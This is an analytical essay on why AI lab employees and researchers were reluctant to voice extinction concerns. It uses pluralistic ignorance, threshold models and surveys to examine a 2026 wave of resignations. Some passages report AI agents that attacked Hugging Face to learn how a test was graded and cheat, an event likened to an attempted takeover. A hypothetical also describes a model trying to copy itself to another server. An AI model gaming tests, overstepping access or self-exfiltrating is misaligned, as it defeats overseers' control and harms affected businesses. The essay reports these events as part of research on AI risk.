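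If the sample was typical and the answers were honest, those two numbers should have been close, because the average student's comfort is the average of what everyone feels. Students seem to have inferred that classmates who drank cheerfully were at ease, while knowing that their own cheerfulness was partly for show. Some of the gap may have come from students who understated their own comfort to look responsible.

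Over a term, the male students' own attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined, but the women's did not. Students who mistakenly believed their attitudes differed from the norm also tended to feel more alienated from the university.

In 2022, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, described a similar pattern among machine learning researchers. He thought information about AGI spread slowly because researchers who changed their minds seldom told their peers. He noted that AGI sounded weird, that colleagues might hear talk of its dangers as an attack on the field, and that scientists had few precedents for holding back research because of its long-term effects. But he thought the main obstacle was that people were nervous about whether their private thoughts were inside the Overton window. He thought money played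 a small part, since researchers could say much more than they did without coming close to having to quit. He recommended that people be far too blunt.

A former researcher at a large technology company's AI lab recognised part of this, and said that mentioning AGI safety there, even over lunch, was a faux pas. It distracted people, implied that their work was harmful, and marked the speaker as a member of an unpopular online subculture. But the researcher doubted that speaking bluntly or making better arguments would help much, because most engineers look to the people around them to decide which moral problems are their responsibility. Another participant found the arguments weak, which would mean that people were hiding less worry than Bensinger supposed.

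Some researchers were certainly concerned. Nolan recalls that in a survey of machine learning researchers that year by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. But Prentice and Miller's test for pluralistic ignorance also requires people's guesses about what their peers think, and the figure covers only the researchers' own views. If the researchers guessed that their colleagues would say 1%, then Bensinger was right that they underestimated how many shared their concern, whereas a guess of 5% would mean they kept quiet for some other reason.

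A joint statement can correct such a mistake, because its readers learn how many others agree. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which the chief executives signed in 2023, says that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that it aims to overcome this obstacle. The statement is a single sentence, so it is easy to sign, but it doesn't include how likely each signatory thinks extinction is or what they would do about it.

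### Granovetter's threshold model

People who know that their colleagues agree may still not want to go first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this problem, with riots as the main example. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. If the model is applied to warnings, someone with a threshold of 0 speaks even if nobody else has, and someone with a threshold of 30 waits until 30 others have spoken.

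If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 speaks first. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, which makes two speakers, enough for the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 have spoken.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody has a threshold of 1 any more. Two people are waiting for a second speaker and the other 97 are waiting for more than that, so nobody else speaks.

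In symbols, let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. If x people have spoken so far, F(x) will have spoken after the next round, and the process stops when

F(x) = x.

In the first group, F(x) = x + 1 for every x up to 99, so the process stops only at 100. In the second, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so it stops at 1.

The average threshold is 49.50 in the first group and 49.51 in the second, so a survey of how willing employees were to speak would find no meaningful difference between the two companies. Yet a newspaper might describe one as in open revolt and the other as a contented workplace with a single dissenter.

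Granovetter found a similar result with thresholds that follow a bell curve. If the average is 25 and the standard deviation is 12, about four people in 100 end up speaking. With a standard deviation of 12.5, nearly all of them do, because there are just enough people with low thresholds to set off the rest.

The stuck group can easily get unstuck if its members can talk privately. Suppose the person with a threshold of 0 and the two with a threshold of 2 agree to speak on the same day. Each of the two then has two others speaking with them, which meets their threshold. The person with a threshold of 3 sees three speakers and joins, and eventually all 100 speak, without any change in anybody's opinion of AI or willingness to take risks.

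Colleagues don't count every speaker equally, and Granovetter allowed for that too. A respected manager who still works at the company may influence them more than a stranger who has left. If the two people with a threshold of 2 counted the first speaker as two people, they would both speak up and the rest of the group would follow.

The model is hard to test because nobody can see thresholds in advance. After the event, one can always find a set of thresholds that would have produced what happened, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model.

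### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Coxon, 27, had worked on making AI more capable since 2023, first at OpenAI and from May 2026 at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". "Neither company is acting responsibly," he added. He said systems would soon exist that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He insisted this was not a marketing stunt.

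He also addressed the argument from futility, asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Alberto in *The Singularity Paradox*, Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears before the announcement, which was his first post on the site.

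Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would vest, so he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, but attacking that company was unlikely to raise its value. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead. His accusation of irresponsibility was therefore mainly about the direction of the companies, and he did not reveal a particular scandal.

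Hubinger replied publicly the same day, beginning "Jacob is correct here", and estimated the risk at above 10% within a decade. Marks, posting in a personal capacity, said that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

One employee had written in a staff group chat that everyone had been saying this already. Another added, "Jacob took the group chat public" and "That's a good thing", according to The Irish Times. Later that week Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Six people told the New York Times that some workers were urging top executives to pause development. On 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk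 and Demis Hassabis soon backed the idea.

After Amodei's essay, employees who called for a slowdown were agreeing with their boss. Statements from the four days before it are therefore better evidence of willingness to speak than the many that followed, although even the earlier ones came after the July statement that Amodei had signed.

### Staff who organised and others who spoke

On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It had begun as a small side project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin suggested that lab staff might be asking whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask how to use their leverage. Yoshua Bengio's call to leave the labs came a month later. In the threshold model, a coalition is useful because its members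 can arrange to speak together. It is not known whether this one has persuaded anyone to speak who would otherwise have kept quiet.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, films interviews with people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and publishes them on its website frominside.ai. It had filmed 22 and published 12 when SMARTmania described the series. Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only person from Anthropic in the series, said he had left because AI needs real government oversight.

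Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Several of the best-known participants, such as Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo, had already been speaking publicly for years. The videos make insiders' fears easier for the public to find, but they provide little evidence that many previously silent people have started to speak.

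David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the drafting of its current framework for managing dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In early October, the same week that news broke of OpenAI dismissing three safety researchers, he published an essay in The Atlantic headed "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had experience making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and to develop new science to ensure that more capable models behave well when nobody is watching.

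The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI replied that it holds models back or pauses training when it needs to slow down. Joshua Achiam, who was still at the company, publicly called the core of the critique "substantial and correct".

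According to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson was not especially worried about extinction. He therefore can't have been waiting for someone else to make the topic respectable to discuss. But he opened his essay by calling resignations like his "something of a cliché" and saying that he was joining a parade of former colleagues. A year or two earlier, he would have had fewer former colleagues to join.

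### What the speakers said about their earlier silence

Coxon has said that when he started at OpenAI, the job felt much like any other mathematical research. He knew the industry was important but felt he could leave the philosophical and strategic questions to others, as 不懂经 recounts. By the end, he thought he might be truly frightened of the next model he was about to help train, or at the latest the one after. He told the New York Times that the change "was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped."

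This explanation resembles that of a new engineer who says nothing because they assume someone senior has already thought of the problem. For much of the three years, Coxon apparently didn't treat the question as his to answer, and he doesn't seem to have been hiding a firm opinion throughout.

Robinson's explanation is that the need for outside safety experts was new, because AI systems had become far more capable and dangerous than those of even six months before. Thezvi disagreed, arguing that ordinary safety problems had held back AI's usefulness for years. If Robinson described his views accurately, he had less to withhold in 2025 than in October 2026.

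The explanation that best fits pluralistic ignorance came from an outsider, Connor Leahy, by then the US director of the campaign group ControlAI. He told the New York Times that people had been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme", and called the September statements "a bit of a dam break". Leahy was likely to see the events that way because he has argued for years that experts hide their fears, but that is no reason to think him wrong.

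Coxon and Robinson did not say they had thought they were alone in their concern. By September, Anthropic employees would have found that hard to believe, because a group chat there was full of the same worry. Some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the private safety chats they were in. Employees might still have misjudged opinion at other companies, or among colleagues who never joined the chats. More often, they probably knew that many others agreed but were unsure who would say so in public. The threshold model describes that situation better than Prentice and Miller's study of students does.

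### A cascade or a change of mind

Thezvi calls what happened a "preference cascade", in which people reveal opinions they already held because others have begun to, and describes Coxon as its tipping point. Alternatively, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may have changed people's opinions. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was graded so that they could cheat. A researcher who had thought loss of control was a distant possibility might reasonably have changed their mind after reading the findings.

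There is good evidence that many people were worried long before July. Staff at several labs had confided serious fears to Gladstone by early 2024. One of its founders told TIME that a theme among people working on unreleased systems was that the work resembled "a Russian roulette game". AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, 19 months before the attack, and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the average was 18%. Only about a tenth of those contacted replied, so the typical researcher may have been less worried.

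There is also good evidence that the attack had an effect. Coxon said it had increased his concern. Nine people told the New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met afterwards to discuss what to do, and that many agreed the industry was building AI too fast. When NDTV asked why safety researchers were leaving, Turner cited agents that "go rogue" and hack real businesses.

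Paul Christiano, whom Leahy had once accused of "the loudest silence", gave three public lectures that autumn on why recent evidence had convinced him that the risk was exceptionally high. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says he thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, and that the main things missing were an ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. He had published little in the preceding years, which might be because he was head of safety at a US government agency from 2024 to 2026.

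The timing suggests a cascade, in which some people spoke because others had. If the attack alone had moved people to speak, their statements should have come in July and August. The statement on controlling the pace of AI did come then. Fortune (2026) reported that its signatories also included Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, and quoted a campaigner who found agreement among so many rival companies "striking". But that statement was cautious, and senior managers had approved it. The bluntest remarks, about AI killing everyone, came in the days after Coxon's post. It is hard to see why Hubinger, Marks and Kirsch would all have chosen that week if they were responding only to the July attack.

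An earlier resignation suggests otherwise. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a warning that the world was "in peril", but no comparable wave of statements followed. If colleagues already had the same fears and were only waiting for someone to go first, one might expect his warning to have prompted them to speak. However, the attack and the July statement both came between February and September, and either could have made people readier to speak. Sharma's warning was also much vaguer than the later accusation against two named companies.

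The explanations are compatible. In Granovetter's example, lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 raises the number of speakers from 1 to 100. The attack could have made only a few employees slightly more willing to speak and still have been necessary for everything that followed. So the number who spoke in September is a poor measure of how far opinions had shifted since June.

The wave may also have been smaller than it looked. Jasmine Wang guessed that the July statement's 1,386 signatories made up 8% to 10% of frontier lab employees, which implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Even if 100 employees had posted their fears under their own names in the week after Coxon's resignation, they would have been less than 1% of that workforce. Press reports named only a handful. Most of the others either had high thresholds for speaking out or were not especially worried.

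Anonymous surveys could separate the two explanations better than the statements can. Researchers could ask the same employees every few months how likely they think a catastrophe is, how likely they think their colleagues consider it, and whether they have shared their own view in public. If private estimates had stayed about the same through July while public statements multiplied in September, that would be strong evidence of a cascade. A jump in private estimates in July would instead suggest that the attack had changed people's minds.

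## Whether ignorance or honest disagreement explains the silence

Many of the lab employees who said nothing after Coxon's resignation may have had no concerns to withhold. The same may be true of most researchers who publish on AI and never mention extinction. If so, contracts, fear and tactics explain much less of the silence than the testimony suggests.

### Three explanations and their predictions

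The silent may not know the arguments, they may know them and disagree, or they may be hiding their concern. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Effect of meeting the arguments | Private concern among the well informed | Anonymous answers compared with public ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not know the arguments | Concern rises | High | About the same |
| They know the arguments and disagree | Little change | Low | About the same |
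| They hide their concern | Little change | High | More worried |

Any large group will contain people of all three kinds, so the realistic question is how common each kind is.

The last column is the hardest to check, because saying nothing in public is not the same as publicly giving a low estimate. A researcher who enters "10%" in an anonymous form and never posts about extinction may be hiding a worry, or may not post much. Survey organizers could test for this by telling a random half of respondents that their answers would be published with their names, and keeping the other half anonymous. If 30% of the anonymous half and 18% of the named half put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, about 12% of researchers would be hiding an estimate that high. The large surveys of AI researchers have not used this design.

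### How well researchers know the arguments

David Krueger knew the arguments for extinction risk before entering the field, but assumed that AI researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years among them, Krueger concluded in *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 article for New Scientist, that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, so by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and worked on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. Researchers dismissed outsiders who raised the danger as ignorant, but in Krueger's experience the researchers themselves often did not know the arguments.

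This was one person's impression of colleagues, and people who find an argument convincing can easily assume that anyone unconvinced has not understood it. Krueger has since become chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed experts on how well they knew several technical terms. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being shut down. Of those who replied, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly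 well. The abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, which overstates their ignorance. A third had little or no idea what the alignment problem was. This is the central problem in AI safety, of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

Respondents who were less familiar with instrumental convergence were somewhat more likely to think that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI (a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity and that view). The relationship is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers, and a handful of people could have produced it. About 9% of the sample, at most ten people or so, were AI safety researchers, who know the term through their work and chose that work because they were worried about AI.

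Suppose that safety researchers rated their familiarity 2.5 points higher than everyone else on Field's scale from 0 to 4, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.4. Those two figures are invented but plausible. On the question about overstated risks, Field's results imply that safety researchers scored 1.72 points lower than the rest, with a standard deviation of 1.19. Even if familiarity made no difference at all within either group, the correlation across the whole sample would be

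0.093 × 0.907 × 2.5 × (−1.72) / (1.4 × 1.19) ≈ −0.22.

The first two numbers are the shares of safety researchers and of everyone else. The result almost exactly matches Field's, so the survey can't show that ordinary researchers would worry more if they knew more.

Field also ran a small experiment on exposure. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short text, which was either a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a real shift of half a point on a five-point scale. Five minutes of reading is also very little exposure.

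People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much the same claim. And 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People can also worry without any technical knowledge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

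A long conversation may change researchers' minds more than a short text does. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all picked from submissions to two major conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates presented arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

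That seems to support the ignorance explanation, though there was no comparison group, a lasting effect need not mean more worry, and interviewees may have said the conversation mattered out of politeness. Opinion was also divided during the interviews. People who rejected the arguments said, for instance, that testing would catch such problems before release, or that designers would not give a system goals that caused them. These may be bad reasons, but the people who gave them had heard the arguments and had an answer. Many others assumed that somebody else was dealing with the problem.

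The interviews also took place before ChatGPT came out, when 22% of participants thought humanity would never build AGI. It would be much harder now to find a machine learning researcher who has not heard the claim that AI might kill everyone, although plenty have probably not heard the arguments for it.

### Why a greatest worry does not measure concern

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey often cited as evidence of disagreement. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Of the 3,718 people who wrote a response to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% gave an answer about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%.

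Responsible AI UK published an account by Ananya Karanam, the main coder of the answers, under a headline suggesting that AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. But the question asked for each researcher's greatest worry, so the answers can't show whether they were also worried about extinction. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 10% and were all certain that AI-generated propaganda would damage the next election, every one of them might name propaganda. The results would then show no one worried about extinction, just as they would if all 100 thought it impossible. Since 3.4% named extinction as their greatest worry, the share who were seriously worried about it could be anywhere from 3.4% to 100%.

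The figure also depends on how the answers were categorised. A further 4.0% wrote about alignment and control, 2.0% about advanced AI, 1.6% about unspecified safety fears and 1.0% about human disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues gave each answer up to three codes, so the share who mentioned existential risk or at least one of these subjects is between 4% and 12%. They might have coded a fear that terrorists would use AI to design a virus that could end civilisation as malicious use.

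A survey that lets people rate each worry separately gives very different results. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the AI Impacts survey from December 2024, says that 46% of researchers thought powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 83% thought the same about the spread of false information, such as deepfakes. If those researchers had been allowed only one worry, most, including many of the 46%, would presumably have picked something other than badly set goals.

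Two polls from 2026 found both disagreement about the main danger of AI and concern about catastrophe within a single group of researchers. In October, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers to name the main danger of the next ten years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose structural harms such as the concentration of power, while fewer chose misaligned AI. Yet more than 40% of the same researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century.

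The other is the study of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when the experts chose their three greatest concerns from 24, only 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. But those who rated that risk put it among the most severe, and it was one of five that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 even with mitigation, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains. (Experts rated severity only in areas they knew, whereas everyone chose top concerns.)

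The 3.4% is more useful as a measure of what comes to mind. A researcher who thinks first of misinformation when AI's dangers come up will talk about misinformation at a conference, without suppressing anything. This may account for much of the field's silence about extinction, and none of the three explanations quite describes it. Such researchers have heard the argument that AI could cause extinction and may even give it some weight, but they seldom think about it.

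O'Donovan and colleagues' survey also contains better evidence of disagreement. Only 9% of respondents thought that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable and a quarter disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Warnings about what AGI might do will seem remote to someone who doubts that it will ever exist.

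### Whether survey probabilities are real beliefs

The strongest numerical evidence that researchers have unspoken concerns comes from AI Impacts. In its December 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 26% gave at least 25%. It is doubtful how firmly they hold that belief, but it would be striking if half the field held it and so few people mentioned it.

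Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he doubted that most respondents to such surveys analyse the risks carefully. He also objected that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction, and that for some questions respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

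A related objection is that many scientists distrust long chains of abstract argument that no experiment can check, and may never have formed an opinion about extinction. When asked for a probability, they give one, as most people would if asked for the chance of war in Europe by 2060. The number doesn't reflect a belief that guides what they do or say otherwise.

Some of the AI Impacts results support this objection. In 2024, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The definitions differ, but it is hard to see why the second should take 56 years longer. In the same survey, 34% preferred a faster pace of development over the next five years and 29% preferred the current pace. If those shares applied to the people who estimated the risk, at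 least 14% of researchers gave a one-in-ten chance or more of something like extinction and still did not want AI to slow down. They may have thought that a slowdown would not help, or the estimate may not have meant much to them.

The numbers are not arbitrary, though. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about extreme outcomes in several ways, and the share of researchers who gave them at least a 10% chance stayed between 38% and 51%. That share should have varied more with the wording if people were answering at random or only echoing one alarming phrase. The team also compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar, but this comparison could not detect whether worried people within each group were more likely to answer.

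About half of the researchers who answer such surveys seem to regard an AI catastrophe as a real possibility, and many of them seem not to have thought about it for long. Few of them are withholding a warning in the way that a safety researcher who stayed silent despite being very worried about the next training run would be. Counting them all as silent dissenters would greatly exaggerate how much suppression there is.

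### Findings that stay behind closed doors

Someone can know every published argument and still lack the evidence that alarmed a colleague. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic, based on 11 weeks that four of its researchers spent at the company. They concluded that AI development there was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that one of its co-founders said this evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors.

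A sceptic of rapid self-improvement complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried, agreed that the debate urgently needed more concrete evidence. They disagree about the danger, but that doesn't mean either is ignorant of the arguments or dishonest. Cotra works at the organisation that saw the evidence, while the sceptic has to decide how far to trust it. If Anthropic published the redacted pages, the sceptic might become more worried, or might find the evidence weaker than METR thought.

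More of the evidence may become private. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers anonymously in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best coding and research systems for internal use. One participant called this "a big risk factor, because there's just less information."

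The same thing can happen within a company. Suppose a lab lets only 15 people see the results of a test in which a model tried to copy itself to another server. An engineer at the lab who works on making the model answer faster tells friends that fears about AI are overblown. The engineer has read the well-known essays and disagrees with them in good faith, but might not if the 15 were allowed to discuss the results. Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff at Anthropic are generally more concerned fits this explanation, since they probably see more. It would also fit if the most worried people joined first and have been promoted since. Either way, courses on AI safety would do little for the engineer, who needs the test results.

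### Avoiding knowledge that would be costly to have

People may also remain ignorant of something because they would rather not know it. In another hypothetical case, a researcher at a frontier lab has access to a folder of safety test transcripts and has heard that they are disturbing. Reading them might force a choice between a job they love and a clear conscience. The researcher always finds something more urgent to do and never opens the folder. When a friend asks whether the work is dangerous, the researcher truthfully says they have seen no evidence that it is.

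A researcher who has never let themselves form a concern is not withholding one. But their silence comes from the same incentives that keep other people quiet, and it is probably more comfortable than hiding a fear. Bengio's admission that he had spent years believing what he needed to believe is the best first-hand account of this. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes Coxon's complaint that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" the stakes. That could describe the same habit, though it could equally describe people who are busy or unconvinced.

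Field suggested that respondents whose opinions barely moved after reading about AI risk might have been defensive, but they might also have found the passages unpersuasive. One respondent objected that a reading extrapolated naively from a graph, which is a good criticism if it is accurate. It is easy to accuse anyone who disagrees of motivated thinking, and the same accusation could be made against someone who has built a career at a safety nonprofit, who would also have a lot to lose from discovering that the danger was small.

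Two signs could help distinguish honest disagreement from avoidance. The first is whether people can state the argument they reject in a form its supporters would accept. Honest critics usually can, while people who have avoided the subject are more likely to give a caricature, such as killer robots from a film. The second is whether people read relevant information when it is easy to get. A lab could offer its staff a ten-minute summary of its worst test results and record only how many open it. People who sincerely think the risk is small have no particular reason to refuse, except lack of time. To account for that, the lab should also offer an equally long summary on a harmless subject and compare how many people open each.

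The most informative test would survey staff before and after a change in what they stand to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company holds a share sale in June and researchers survey staff anonymously in May and September. In May, employees with a lot of shares to sell and employees with none both put the risk of catastrophe at 6% on average. In September, those who sold shares put it at 9% and the others at 7%. News over the summer would presumably have affected both groups, so the extra two percentage points suggest that money had been lowering the first group's estimates. If honest disagreement explained the silence, both groups' estimates would move by the same amount. Both surveys need to be anonymous because otherwise the sale might only have freed people to admit what they already believed.

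Comparing staff who stay with staff who leave would be much easier but less useful, because people who resign over safety are more worried than those who remain, and in many cases that worry is why they resigned.

### How the explanations fit different groups

Ignorance of the arguments is the least plausible explanation for insiders' silence, at least for research staff. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had evidently encountered the argument that automated AI research could escape human control. John Schulman, a well-known AI researcher who signed it, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 of 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Eleven of the 25 were current or former employees of frontier labs. The sample was far from random,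 since the team had invited 182 people, many because they had written about the subject, but the interviews do show that informed people can be very concerned in private.

There is also direct testimony that senior insiders suppress their concerns. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he had heard the same people express fear privately. The third explanation predicts this difference between public and private statements, although the evidence here is one former employee's memory of private conversations. Among people who work on safety or run the companies, hiding or softening a concern probably explains more of the silence than disagreement does. The rest of the workforce is much harder to judge. Most employees signed nothing, and some have said openly that they think the risk is tiny. No anonymous survey of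 a whole lab has shown how many of the others agree with them, how many have never seen the alarming results, and how many prefer not to look.

Outside experts fall into at least two groups. Policy specialists who discuss existential risk freely in private but leave it out of their submissions obviously know the arguments and, according to Segerie, believe them. Suppression explains their silence better than it explains anyone else's. University researchers who study the same questions could have used anonymous interviews to reveal any fears they were hiding to seem respectable, but the academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than the lab researchers were. That looks like real disagreement, perhaps made stronger because academics can't see what the labs see. However, the study included only nine academics, five of them doctoral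 students, and interviewed them more than a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

Suppression doesn't explain the silence of the wider research community well. O'Donovan and colleagues gave thousands of researchers a blank text box, and the researchers had no reason to fear the consequences of filling it in. The researchers' answers covered dozens of topics, most commonly malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs. If fear of extinction were widespread in the field, they would have mentioned it more often. Part of the silence comes from unfamiliarity, and part from disagreement about whether AGI is coming. In the Cybernews poll, which closed a month after Coxon's resignation, more than half of the researchers still thought that AGI would require a technological breakthrough. Many of the rest seem to have a moderate worry that they have never examined closely and would mention only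 if asked.
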